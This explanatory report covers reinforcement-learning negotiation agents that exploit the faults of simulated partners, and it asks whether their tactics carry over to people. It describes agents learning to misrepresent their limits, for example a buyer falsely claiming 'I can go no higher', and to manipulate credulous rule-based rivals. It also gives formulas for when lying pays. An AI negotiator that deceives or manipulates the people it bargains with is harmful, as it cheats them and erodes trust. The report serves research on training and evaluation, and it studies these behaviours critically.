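# Negotiation agents that exploit simulated partners, and whether their tactics work on people

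## What is a simulated negotiation partner?

A simulated negotiation partner is a computer program that takes the place of a person while developers train or test a negotiation agent. The agent is another program, which bargains on someone's behalf over a price or a division of goods. Training rewards the agent for good results against the simulated partner, so it learns whatever produces them. Some of this is ordinary bargaining skill, but some may depend on the partner having faults or being easier to fool than a person. Developers can't tell from the training scores alone which of these the agent has learned, or what will happen when it bargains with people.

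### A bargain over a bag of rice

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models that haggle with each other, introduces bargaining with the example of a kilogram of white rice. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00, so she has no reason to pay more. The seller can sell it to the market for $1.00, so he has no reason to take less. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each still prefers a deal to no deal. The gap between them, here $1.00, is the surplus, and the price only determines how they split it. At $1.20 the buyer gains 80 cents and the seller 20, while at $1.50 each gains 50. If they part without a deal, which negotiators call a walk-away, neither gets any of the surplus.

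Walking away is sometimes right. If the buyer could find the rice elsewhere for 90 cents, no price would suit both parties. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as negotiators, deliberately includes such cases and counts any agreement in them as a failure.

Private information makes haggling difficult. If both parties knew both limits, $1.50 would be an obvious price. (It is the Nash bargaining solution, the price *p* that maximizes the product of the two gains, (2.00 − *p*) × (*p* − 1.00).) But the buyer normally knows only her own limit, and she has a reason to act as if the rice were worth $1.30 to her. The seller has the same reason to act as if he could not go below $1.70. If both keep up the act, they part without a deal, although there was a dollar to share. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general,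 no bargaining procedure that both sides would join freely can rule out such missed deals.

Zhang and colleagues therefore write an agent's average gain as the agreement rate, meaning the share of negotiations that end in a deal, times the average gain in those deals. A tactic that improves every deal an agent makes can still lower its average gain if too many negotiations fail. For example, a rice buyer who takes 80 cents of the surplus in each deal but closes only half of her negotiations earns 40 cents on average, while a buyer who settles for 50 cents and closes nine in ten earns 45.

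### Books, hats and balls

Much of the early evidence comes from a bargaining game now known as DealOrNoDeal, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI research group and Georgia Tech introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and divide it by typing messages to each other. Each player has a private list of what a book, a hat and a ball are worth to them, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. Once either player marks the deal as agreed, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score 0 if their entries conflict or if they give up without a deal, which they may do after ten turns.

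In one of the published dialogues, the pool held one book, one hat and three balls. The human player valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. The agent took the book and the hat for 10 points, and the human took the balls for 6. Their combined score of 16 depended on who got which items, whereas with the rice, every cent that one side gains comes from the other. Because the values are hidden, players can also bluff. A player who does not care about the balls can pretend to want them, then give them up in return for something.

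### Learning from the score

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training then adjusts its internal settings to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. In DealOrNoDeal, the reward was the agent's score at the end of the dialogue. Lewis and colleagues subtracted the running average of the agent's earlier scores from this reward and used the difference to raise or lower the probability of every word the agent had produced, with later words counting for more. For example, an agent that had averaged 6 points became slightly more likely to talk the same way again after scoring 9, and less likely to after a walk-away that scored 0. The calculation doesn't measure whether the words were true or why the partner gave in.

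Newer systems use the same principle. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to buy products from a simulated seller. The reward for a deal was the buyer's share of the surplus. In the rice example, a buyer who pays $1.20 receives a reward of 0.8, and one who pays the full $2.00 or walks away receives 0. A buyer who offers more than the limit receives a penalty of −1.

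Learning this way takes a great many conversations. Lewis and colleagues used 4,086 simulated dialogues. Liu and colleagues ran 512 for each of about 60 updates, or about 30,000 in total, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 1,024 for each training step. When Lewis's group collected dialogues between people, they paid each participant 15 cents per dialogue plus a small bonus for a maximum score. At that rate, the dialogues in Liu's study would cost about $4,600 before bonuses, so for a single run, time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Each update needs fresh conversations with the newest version of the agent, so hundreds of people would have to be at their keyboards for each of the 60 rounds. As *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) points out, developers would also have to recruit a new group every time they trained an agent.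 *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) calls learning from scratch with real users impractical for this reason, and recommends starting with simulation and then learning further from real people.

### Three kinds of partner

A rule-based partner follows hand-written rules. The older version, common in research on systems that help a user complete a task, works through an agenda of things to ask for and things to tell the system. Zhang and colleagues built a modern one for bargaining. At the start of each negotiation, their program draws a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas then determine its opening price, its counter-offers, and when it accepts or walks away. The tone of its messages varies but never affects the accompanying price.

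A rule-based partner is attractive because the tester knows everything about it and can even calculate the best way to bargain with it. Zhang and colleagues note that they are not claiming the best policy against their program is also the best way to bargain with humans. A rule-based partner has only the reactions its author thought of, so if the author wrote no rule for taking offence, an agent can insult it without consequence. Its language is also less varied than a person's, and *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) warns that agents trained on such uniform phrasing may do badly in real use.

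An imitation partner learns from recordings of people instead. Lewis's group collected 5,808 dialogues between human players and trained a model to predict what a person would write next. They used a fixed copy of this model as the agent's opponent, because the two drifted away from human language when both were learning. An imitation partner sounds more like a person than a set of rules does, but it is trained only to continue a dialogue plausibly, without regard to points. Lewis and colleagues found that models of this kind compromise too readily. The human players were generally honest, so the recordings contain few lies and presumably few examples of how people react when they catch one. An agent that learns by trial and error will eventually produce messages that are rare in the recordings, so the partner will have little data on how a person would respond.

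The third kind, the language-model partner, needs no rules for its replies and no recordings of negotiations. The developer tells a general language model that it is a seller and gives it a cost and some instructions. Liu and colleagues did this with a model from the Qwen family, and *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the seller for a buyer in training. These partners are fluent and can discuss any product, but instruction tuning rewards them for being helpful and engaged, which makes them poor at imitating a customer who has lost interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, gives this explanation for why simulated customers kept asking about prices at points where real ones had said "busy". Chen's data come from one Chinese matchmaking service, and the explanation is an inference that the study did not test directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in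 User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks, also found the simulators too cooperative.

A second problem with a language-model partner is that its reservation price is only a sentence in its instructions, and nothing forces the model to follow it. Liu and colleagues therefore placed a check between the two parties to intercept any reply in which the seller went below its own cost. Without the check, the buyer could have learned to win concessions that no shopkeeper would make.

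Researchers knew about the risk of training agents with simulated partners well before language models became the usual simulators. The 2018 survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* reports that an agent fitted too closely to one simulated user often does badly with a different simulator or with people.

### Four things that look alike

Suppose an agent buying the rice can pay at most $2.00 and gets it for very little. It could have done so in several ways, and the word "exploit" is too loose to distinguish them.

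The agent may simply have bargained hard. "My offer is still $1.10" repeats a low bid and contains nothing false. Keeping quiet about one's limit is also hard bargaining. Miceli-Barone and colleagues score honesty from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for helpfulness against one's own interest, and they give withholding information without misleading anyone a neutral 2.

A misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement about one's own preferences, limits or alternatives, such as "I can't pay a cent over $1.20" from a buyer who could pay more. It works only if the partner has some credulity, meaning that it tends to accept claims it cannot check. Trained agents do make such statements. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne, opened at $10, and closed the deal at $30 by saying "I can go no higher." Liu and colleagues present this as skilled persuasion,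 which it may be, but the statement was false because the buyer's budget allowed another $26.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the partner or by exploiting a weakness in how it decides. "Yes or no, I'm counting to three" makes no claim, so if it works, it is because people choose badly in a hurry. Misrepresentation is also manipulation, but only if the partner believes the lie and acts on it. The border with hard bargaining is blurred, because mentioning a real deadline is fair even though it can also hurry the partner. Comparing the agent's words with its actual limit is enough to show misrepresentation, but showing manipulation requires some evidence of why the partner gave in.

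In another case, an agent offers 90 cents to a language-model seller that fails to account for its $1.00 cost and accepts. The offer is sincere and puts no pressure on the seller. The agent has found a quirk, a recurring fault in a simulated partner that most people don't have.

Some cases fall between these. The agents of Lewis and colleagues sometimes opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human recordings, messages that began with those words usually came near the end and rarely led to more haggling, so Lewis and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to use the phrase to get offers accepted. That seems to exploit a quirk in the imitation partner, but a human reader could fairly call it misleading, and the people who encountered it found it frustrating.

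A reader also can't always tell from the transcript whether a negotiator is lying. "I can't pay a cent over $1.20" is honest hard bargaining if the buyer's limit really is $1.20, and a lie if the limit is higher. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave both reservation prices to the language model that rated honesty in their experiments, which it needed to distinguish a firm buyer from a lying one.

### What can happen with people

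A tactic that an agent learned against a simulated partner may have one of three outcomes when the agent uses it on people. It may work, raising the agent's average gain as it did in training. The extent to which this happens is called transfer. The tactic may instead provoke distrust, and people who feel cheated or bullied may walk away from deals that would have left them better off. Or it may have no effect, because people ignore the words that swayed the simulated partner.

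Of the four kinds of behaviour, using a quirk of the simulated partner is the least likely to work on people, since by definition most people lack the quirk. Hard bargaining should work better, because human sellers also have limits and make concessions, though they can take offence. It is hard to guess in advance whether misrepresentation and manipulation will work. People are also credulous and have weaknesses, but not necessarily the same weaknesses as the simulated partner.

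The outcomes can also occur together. In DealOrNoDeal, the most heavily optimised agent won more points than an untrained imitator in the deals it closed with people, but it closed fewer deals. Counting only completed deals would make this look like a success, so a fair comparison has to score each walk-away as zero.

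## Why does training find the partner's weaknesses?

An agent can learn to exploit its simulated partner's faults without being programmed to look for them, because in training, exploiting a fault can raise its score as reliably as making a good argument. How much this matters with people depends on how far their reactions differ from the simulated partner's. Simple arithmetic shows that even a modest difference can significantly worsen the agent's results.

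### The best response to one partner

In game theory, a best response is the strategy that earns the most against one particular opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define it as

BR(σ₂) = argmax over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies and u₁ is what the first player earns on average. The formula applies to a foolish opponent as well as to a sensible one. If a poker player always folds after two raises, the best response is to raise twice on every hand, however bad the cards.

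A negotiation agent in training faces the same problem, with its average reward as u₁ and the simulated partner as σ₂. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that any reinforcement learning method can search for a best response to the other players when their strategies stay fixed. The partner's habits are then part of the agent's environment, like the rules of the game.

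Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, make the same point about simulated users in general. They treat the user as a process that turns the conversation so far, plus the agent's latest message, into what comes next. This process is nearly deterministic when a language model plays the user, because its replies are predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An agent that has practised only with the predictable version may respond poorly when a real conversation takes a different course.

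Johanson and colleagues tested how badly a best response can do against an opponent it wasn't designed for. They recorded seven poker programs, typically for five million hands each, built a model of each program from the frequencies of its actions, and calculated a response to the model. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 against A60 but lost to all seven other programs it played, by between 305 and 701. Despite its weakness, A60 beat all six responses designed for other programs. Poker has no conversation and no gains to share, so the size of these losses doesn't carry over to bargaining, but the definition of a best response is the same in both.

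Training only approximates a best response, because an agent can learn only from what it tries. Lewis and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate people, then gave it another update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. Miceli-Barone and colleagues slightly penalized their agents for drifting from the original language model. Such measures make an agent less likely to find a truly bizarre fault in its partner. They do much less to prevent ordinary tactics such as insisting or overstating a cost, because language models already use these before any training in bargaining, and training only has to make them more frequent.

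### Credit for everything before a good deal

Written as a formula, the update that Lewis and colleagues made after each dialogue changed the agent's settings in proportion to

Σ γ^(T−t) · (r − μ) · ∇ log p(xₜ)

The sum is over the words xₜ the agent produced. The agent's final score is r, the running average of its scores is μ, and the length of the dialogue is T. The last factor is the change in the settings that would make the word more likely. The discount γ was 0.95, so a score 3 points above average gives the last word a weight of 3 and a word twenty places earlier a weight of about 1.1.

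When a dialogue ends in a good deal, training gives credit to all the agent's words, including those that did nothing to win it. Over thousands of dialogues, this luck mostly cancels out, because a useless phrase comes before bad deals about as often as before good ones. But if a fault in the partner makes it reliably give in to a certain phrase, that phrase keeps appearing before good deals, and training makes the agent more likely to use it each time.

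*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from DealOrNoDeal. The imitation partner valued the hat at 7, each of the three balls at 1 and the two books at nothing. The agent first asked for the balls, the hat and a book. The partner offered the balls and one book, the agent replied "i will take the balls and hat", and the partner answered "deal". The agent scored 8, and the partner got the two books and 0 points, the same score as if there had been no deal. If the agent had been averaging 6, its score of 8 would lead training to make the insistent reply more likely, just as it would if the partner had never wanted the hat.

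Chawla and colleagues trace this eagerness to the human dialogues used to train the partner. About 80% of them end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree whether or not the deal is good. The people presumably agreed because the deals were worth having, but the model learned their tendency to agree better than their reasons for agreeing. An agent trained with such a partner has little reason to compromise, and when two copies of the agent played each other, they got stuck repeating their demands.

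A further experiment supports this explanation. Chawla and colleagues trained another agent with the same selfish reward, but against a stubborn partner that could leave it with no deal and no points. People walked away from 9.7% of their negotiations with this agent, compared with 19.8% for the agent trained against the imitation partner. Since both agents had the same reward, the difference must come from their training partners.

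Agents can also earn undeserved rewards from simulated users outside negotiation. *ARGUS* (2026), which presents a method for keeping simulated users to their instructions, examined customer-service and booking tasks that agents had completed successfully. With the older simulators it tested, the simulated user had broken its instructions in 48.1% to 60.6% of these successes, for instance by revealing information too early or giving way when the agent struggled. With its own simulator, the figure was still 33.6%. *ARGUS* warns that agents rewarded only for success could learn to rely on such lapses, although these figures come from testing rather than training.

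### A demand that is too high

An invented example shows how an agent can keep improving in training while it gets worse with people. Suppose an agent demands *d* points out of 10, and the other side either accepts or walks away. The probability of acceptance is 1 − (*d*/*k*)², where *k* is the demand at which that probability reaches zero. For the simulated partner, *k* is 12, so even a demand for all 10 points succeeds 31% of the time. For people, *k* is 8, so their acceptance falls faster as the demand grows, and they refuse any demand of 8 points or more.

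The agent's average score from demanding *d* is *d* × (1 − (*d*/*k*)²). The slope of this function is 1 − 3*d*²/*k*², which is zero at *d* = *k*/√3, where the score is highest. The best demand is therefore 6.93 against the simulated partner and 4.62 against people.

| Demand | Simulated partner accepts | Average score in simulation | People accept | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
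| 3.00 | 94% | 2.81 | 86% | 2.58 |
| 4.62 | 85% | 3.93 | 67% | 3.08 |
| 6.00 | 75% | 4.50 | 44% | 2.63 |
| 6.93 | 67% | 4.62 | 25% | 1.73 |
| 8.00 | 56% | 4.44 | 0% | 0.00 |

Training settles on a demand of 6.93, with a predicted average score of 4.62 points. With people, the agent earns 1.73 points, although it could have earned 3.08 with the best demand, 4.62. The best demand and the predicted score are equal by coincidence.

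An agent that starts with modest demands scores higher with both simulated and human partners as it raises its demands, until they reach 4.62. After that, its score with people falls while its score in simulation keeps rising, so a developer who sees only the simulation cannot tell when to stop training. The tradeoff is especially poor at the end of training, when raising the demand from 6.00 to 6.93 adds 0.12 points in simulation but loses 0.89 with people.

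An error in the other direction would do less damage. If the simulated partner were tougher than people by the same amount, with a *k* of 4, the agent would learn to demand 2.31 and earn 2.12 with people, which is well below 3.08 but better than 1.73. This comparison depends on the shape of the curve, which I chose only as an illustration, but it fits with the benefit that Chawla and colleagues found from a stubborn partner.

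### When a lie pays

The same reasoning applies to false claims. Suppose that a negotiator expects V₀ points without the claim, V₁ if the other side believes it, and V_L if the other side catches the lie. If *q* is the chance of being caught, lying earns (1 − *q*) × V₁ + *q* × V_L on average. This is more than V₀ when

*q* < (V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ − V_L)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false claim gets the agent 7 if the other side believes it and 0 if they catch it, while honest negotiation gets 5. Lying then gets more on average only if *q*, the chance of being caught, is below 2/7, or about 0.29. A simulated partner that never checks anything keeps *q* close to zero, so lying gets nearly 7 and training favours it. With people who catch the lie 40% of the time, lying gets an average of 4.2, which is less than the agent would get by telling the truth.

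According to the formula, lying to people still benefits the agent if they catch fewer than 29% of its lies. The threshold also depends on how people respond when they catch a lie. If they carry on bargaining, so that a failed lie still leaves the agent with 4 points, the threshold rises to 67%. A simulated partner can therefore encourage lying in two ways, by failing to detect lies or by failing to penalize the ones it detects.

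In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so lying could not damage their reputations. The agents were rewarded for their share of the surplus, with nothing extra for deceit, yet the honesty rating of a buyer trained against an unchanging seller fell by about 0.35 on a five-point scale. The corresponding fall for a trained seller was 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the training method.

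It is less clear that the lies themselves earned the money. The trained agents also made more aggressive offers, and in tests before training, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the better-informed party misled the other but still got the smaller share. When a misleading message accompanies an aggressive offer, training credits the message for the resulting price even if the offer alone produced it. Training could therefore make an agent less honest even if the lies don't help it.

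### Weaknesses that people share

A tactic that works on the simulated partner should also work on people if they share the weakness it exploits, but not if that weakness is peculiar to the simulated partner. Two tactics that earn the same in training may therefore do very differently with people, because the partner may give in to them for different reasons.

Bluffing about the balls in DealOrNoDeal relies on information that people and programs both lack, so it has a reasonable chance of working on people. Opening a counter-offer with "I agree" relies on a pattern in the recordings, and a person who reads the rest of the message will notice the counter-offer. An even more obvious quirk is that a language-model buyer may pay more than its own limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that one of their trained sellers charged more than the buyer's limit, on average, in the deals it closed.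 Few people would knowingly pay more than they could pay elsewhere.

People share many of an imitation partner's weaknesses, but to a different degree. For example, they sometimes give in to a repeated demand, but less readily. In the acceptance example, both kinds of partner accept some large demands, and the loss comes entirely from the difference between 12 and 8. Some of what the agent learns is useful, since a demand of 4.62 is better than one of 3.00 with both, but training raises the demand higher than is best with people.

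In the poker experiments, two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, shared weaknesses. They used the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The response that Johanson and colleagues calculated for S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the response designed for S1239 won 106. About 70% of the gain therefore carried over, but the two programs were nearly identical, and a language model and a person are much less alike.

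Suh and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though they studied writing help rather than bargaining. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users, with the same training method and the same language models as judges. The copy that practised with a role-playing language model improved its score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. People preferred a copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58.1% of the time over the untrained assistant. The study had 283 participants. Searching for a best response doesn't seem harmful in itself, and it can produce a useful assistant if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one.

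Calling a weakness "shared" is a prediction only if the developer does it before testing the tactic on people, since anyone can apply the label after the tactic has worked. Before the test, the developer can check what the tactic depends on, for instance whether the partner still gives in when its own values make the deal worthless.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio puts a number on how much of a gain survives:

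transfer ratio = (agent's score with people − baseline's score with people) / (agent's score in simulation − baseline's score in simulation)

The baseline is usually the agent before reinforcement learning. If the agent improved in simulation, a ratio of 1 means that it gained as much with people as it did in simulation, 0 means that it gained nothing with people, and a negative ratio means that training made it worse with people. The ratio was defined for this report and is not a standard measure in the field.

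In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, for example, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against the imitation partner from 5.4 points to 7.1, but its average with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The ratio of the change with people to the change against the imitation partner is −0.4 divided by 1.7, or −0.24. They published these averages without margins of error, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, and even its sign could be partly chance.

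A single ratio also doesn't show why the score changed. In completed deals alone, the same agent's average with people rose from 6.2 to 6.4, which would give a ratio of +0.12, so the loss came from walk-aways. An agent might also learn one tactic that works on people and another that offends them, and end up with a ratio near zero. The ratio doesn't include the other side's losses, so an agent that successfully cheats people could have a perfect ratio of 1.

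The choice of baseline can matter even more. In the invented acceptance example, the same trained agent, tested on the same people, has a ratio of +0.09 when the baseline demands 1.5 points and −1.97 when the baseline already makes the best demand for people, 4.62. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if their baselines are. A ratio also means little when the gain in simulation was small, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies any error. Sometimes no ratio can be calculated, as when Suh and colleagues scored their assistants out of 100 in simulation but asked people which of two replies they preferred.

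## What do agents learn against rule-based partners?

Between 2014 and 2020, researchers trained agents against rule-based partners. Some partners believed every claim, some punished deceit, and others made concessions based on how much time had passed. The agents were much simpler than today's language models. They chose from a short list of sentences or exchanged only numbers, so researchers could easily count how often they misled their partners.

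### A rival that believes everything

Ioannis Efstathiou and Oliver Lemon of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh invented a two-player trading game called Taikun, which they describe in *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents* (2014). The players swap wheat, rocks and sheep, one for one. The agent needs four wheat and five rocks to win. Its partner needs four wheat and five sheep, but the agent doesn't know this. In every round the game gives each player two units of a random resource or takes one away, so somebody eventually wins even if nobody trades.

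Besides proposing trades, the agent could claim that it really needed wheat, rock or sheep. The partner treated these claims as true and used them to obstruct the agent. If the agent claimed to need rock, the partner became less likely to give away rock and more likely to give away wheat and sheep. The agent could therefore get wheat or sheep by claiming to need rock.

The agent kept a table estimating how well each move would turn out in each situation. It received 1,000 points for a win and lost 100 for a defeat, with no reward for deceit itself. After 5.5 million training games, it won 55.6% of 20,000 test games. An agent without the three statements, trained against a partner with the same trading rules, won 49.2%. The 10.5% improvement reported in Efstathiou and Lemon's abstract is the change in the agent's lead over its partner. The agent's own win rate rose by 6.4 percentage points.

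In a doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations*, Efstathiou (2016) repeated the experiment with a better learning method, and the win rate rose from 49.5% to 59.2%. The agent told almost no outright lies. In 20,000 games it truthfully claimed to need rocks 87,123 times and wheat 68,974 times, and it falsely claimed to need sheep 18 times. The true statements were misleading because they suggested that the agent didn't need anything else. They led the partner to give up sheep, which only the partner needed and which the agent could then trade for rocks. In the 2014 experiment, the agent often falsely claimed to need sheep. The reward favored neither lying nor misleading with true statements, and which one the agent learned seems to have depended on details of the training.

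Whether a person could fall for this depends partly on whether the partner's behaviour was reasonable. Efstathiou argues that it was, and tested the argument by training agents against partners that always held back one resource and otherwise traded at random. A partner that never gave up wheat won 47.9% of its games, and one that never gave up rocks won 44.5%. The careful rule-based partner that ignored all statements won 45.6%, so holding back wheat or rocks worked about as well as that partner's strategy. A partner that held back sheep won only 35.1%, so the lie about sheep could considerably reduce a partner's chance of winning.

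These results support obstructing a rival, but not believing what the rival says. A player who expects obstruction has no reason to announce a real need, and a person would probably work this out after a few rounds. The partner in Taikun heard nearly eight announcements of need per game and reacted to every one. A person might well believe the first one, but repeating them this often exploits the partner's fixed rule.

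Two other experiments in the thesis show how much the agent's success depended on that rule. In an earlier version of the game, where the partner's reactions carried over from one game to the next, the agent won 17,740 of 20,000 games (89%), compared with 51% for an agent without the statements. But when Efstathiou combined the partner's gullible rules with the ones that ignored statements, the agent won 50.7% of games and lost its advantage.

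### A partner that punishes deceit

People can change how they bargain when somebody treats them badly. In *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014) point out that training against a fixed partner ignores this. Their example is a negotiator so arrogant that the others change their whole strategy to punish her. Instead, they had two agents learn at the same time. The alternative is to write the punishment into the partner's rules.

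*Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2014) studies a partner that refuses to trade for the rest of the game once it catches the agent manipulating it. Efstathiou's thesis compares this penalty with a harsher one, in which the partner immediately wins. The partner had a 10% chance of detecting manipulation the first time the agent stated a need, and the chance rose with each further statement, reaching 100% at the tenth. Efstathiou also tried a more lenient version of the refusal penalty, in which the chance started at 5% and reached 100% at the twentieth statement.

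| Partner's response to statements of need | Agent wins | Partner wins | Statements per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 49.5% | 45.6% | Not available to the agent |
| Believes them, never detects manipulation | 59.2% | 39.8% | 7.8 |
| Stops trading on detection (chance starts at 5%) | 51.8% | 45.6% | Not reported |
| Stops trading on detection (chance starts at 10%) | 50.9% | 46.3% | 3.9 |
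| Wins immediately on detection (chance starts at 10%) | 49.7% | 46.2% | 0 |

The threat of immediate defeat eliminated manipulation. The threat of a trade boycott only halved it, and the agent still won slightly more often than it would have without manipulation. This fits the earlier formula for when lying is worthwhile, since a boycott is a mild punishment in Taikun, where players keep receiving resources. A refusal to trade is harsher for someone buying a bag of rice, because it ends the negotiation and leaves the buyer with nothing. The boycott experiments also used only 150,000 training games, a tenth as many as the others, so the agent may not have finished learning when to stop.

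With the boycott, the agent made half as many statements, but about a third of them were outright lies about sheep, compared with almost none before. Efstathiou's explanation is that claiming to need rocks or sheep brought in wheat, which both players needed. The penalty didn't discourage lying because the partner's detector didn't check whether a statement was true. "I really need rock" carried the same risk as "I really need sheep", although only the second was false. An agent trained against Taikun's detector therefore learns to make fewer statements, but not to make them believable or true. A person is more likely to catch a lie by noticing a contradiction, such as when someone who claims to need sheep keeps giving them away.

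### Honest and dishonest traders in Catan

Efstathiou and Lemon then moved to a simplified version of *Settlers of Catan*, a board game in which players collect and trade resources to build roads, settlements and cities. In their 2015 paper, *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models*, the agent no longer had special sentences for manipulation. Instead, every trade offer affected what the partner believed the agent needed. This is closer to how people play, since a player who hears a rival ask for brick may conclude that the rival is short of it.

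An honest agent trained with a partner that accepted every trade, and it learned to collect the resources for a city in 96.8% of its games. A dishonest agent could ask for resources it didn't need and offer resources without checking that it had them. It trained with a partner that tried to block whatever it seemed to want.

Efstathiou and Lemon, in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Negotiation Policies* (2016), tested both agents in a full four-player version of the game. Each agent played 10,000 games against three copies of an opponent, so an evenly matched player would win 25%. The ordinary opponents, called Bots, were expert programs with hand-written rules. The "manipulated" Bots changed what they offered and asked for in response to the dishonest agent's proposals. The third kind of opponent, Bayes, was a Bot that based its trade offers on records of human games and correctly reproduced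 65.7% of the human moves.

| Opponents | Honest agent wins | Dishonest agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bots | 32.7% | No test |
| Manipulated Bots, basic version | No test | 36.4% |
| Manipulated Bots that also consider their building plan | No test | 34.2% |
| Manipulated Bots that consider their plan and the quantities it needs | No test | 34.3% |
| Bayes | 36.3% | 35.8% |

The dishonest agent's results against manipulated Bots were between 1.5 and 3.7 points better than the honest agent's result against ordinary Bots. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of dishonesty, because the opponents were different. The rules that made the manipulated Bots credulous may also have made them worse players, in which case the honest agent would have beaten them more often too. Measuring the value of lying would require both agents to play both kinds of Bot.

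Only the Bayes opponents faced both agents, and the honest agent did half a point better against them, a difference small enough to be chance. Efstathiou and Lemon nevertheless take the dishonest agent's 35.8% as evidence that manipulation affected these opponents, and that it may have affected the people whose games they were based on. The honest agent did just as well without manipulation, which undermines this argument. Because the Bayes opponents copied human offers, this comparison is also the closest the experiment comes to a test on people, and it shows no benefit from lying. Keizer, Guhe and colleagues later tested Catan negotiators on human players in *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*.

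The honest agent's success against the ordinary Bots is impressive because it trained with a very unrealistic partner, one that never refused a trade. It may have succeeded partly because it learned only which offers to make, while a Bot's existing rules handled the rest of the game, including where to build. Knowing which resources to ask for is useful against any opponent, so the agent could learn it even from a partner that accepted every offer.

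Learning to infer a partner's preferences also involved no lies, but it did less well in the full game. Efstathiou and Lemon (2016), in *Learning Better Trading Dialogue Policies by Inferring Opponent Preferences*, trained an agent to track which resources its partner accepted and refused. Against a simple partner, this raised its rate of reaching its trading goal from 28.1% to 52.5%. People also reveal their preferences through the offers they accept, so the skill doesn't depend on a fault in the partner. But in 50,000 four-player games against ordinary Bots, which are more capable, the agent won 25.2%, about the 25% expected from evenly matched players. The honest agent, which didn't track preferences, had won 32.7% against the same kind of opponent, though it had also trained with a different partner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking preferences.

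### Waiting for a concession

Agents can exploit a partner that has no beliefs. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks that exchanged numerical offers without words. The parties divided three items, worth 1, 2 and 3 points to the agent and 3, 2 and 1 to its partner. The agent lost a point if they failed to agree within 20 rounds.

Some of the partners were time-based, meaning that their demands fell on a fixed schedule. With a reservation value of zero, the share of the maximum score that such a partner is willing to give up after *t* of *T* rounds is

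(*t*/*T*)^(1/*c*)

where *c* controls how early it concedes. Halfway to the deadline, a partner with *c* = 1 gives up 50%. A stubborn partner with *c* = 0.3, a type that negotiation researchers call Boulware, gives up only 10%, and one with *c* = 3, known as a Conceder, gives up 79%. All of them give up nearly everything by the end, so the best response is to wait until just before the deadline.

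Waiting is less attractive if the deal loses value over time. Suppose it keeps a fraction *d* of its value each round. The agent then wants to maximize (*t*/*T*)^(1/*c*) × *d*^*t*, and setting the slope to zero gives

*t* = −1 / (*c* ln *d*)

For a partner with *c* = 1, the best time to settle is between rounds 9 and 10 if the deal loses 10% of its value per round, and round 6 if it loses 15%. When the formula gives a time after the deadline, the agent should wait as long as it safely can.

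Chang's agent had to discover this by trial and error. It earned more when it happened to wait, so it waited longer, until it began to miss the deadline and its rewards fell sharply. It eventually learned to accept slightly before the ideal moment. Waiting was harder when the agent made the offers, because a generous offer would end the negotiation too soon. It learned to make offers the partner would refuse until the partner's demands had fallen far enough. When delay did not reduce the value of a deal, its negotiations lasted an average of 15.1 rounds against a partner with *c* = 1 and 16.9 against one with *c* = 0.3. In one set of tests against the *c* = 1 partner, the best version of the agent averaged 5.05 of 6 possible points.

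The agent's tactic of waiting could also work on people, who may become more flexible as a deadline approaches. But the rule-based partner's concessions depended only on the clock, so it gave up just as much to an agent that had made fifteen unacceptable offers as to one that had tried to compromise. A person might leave after the fifth such offer or might also wait, and two negotiators who both wait for the other to concede can easily end up without a deal.

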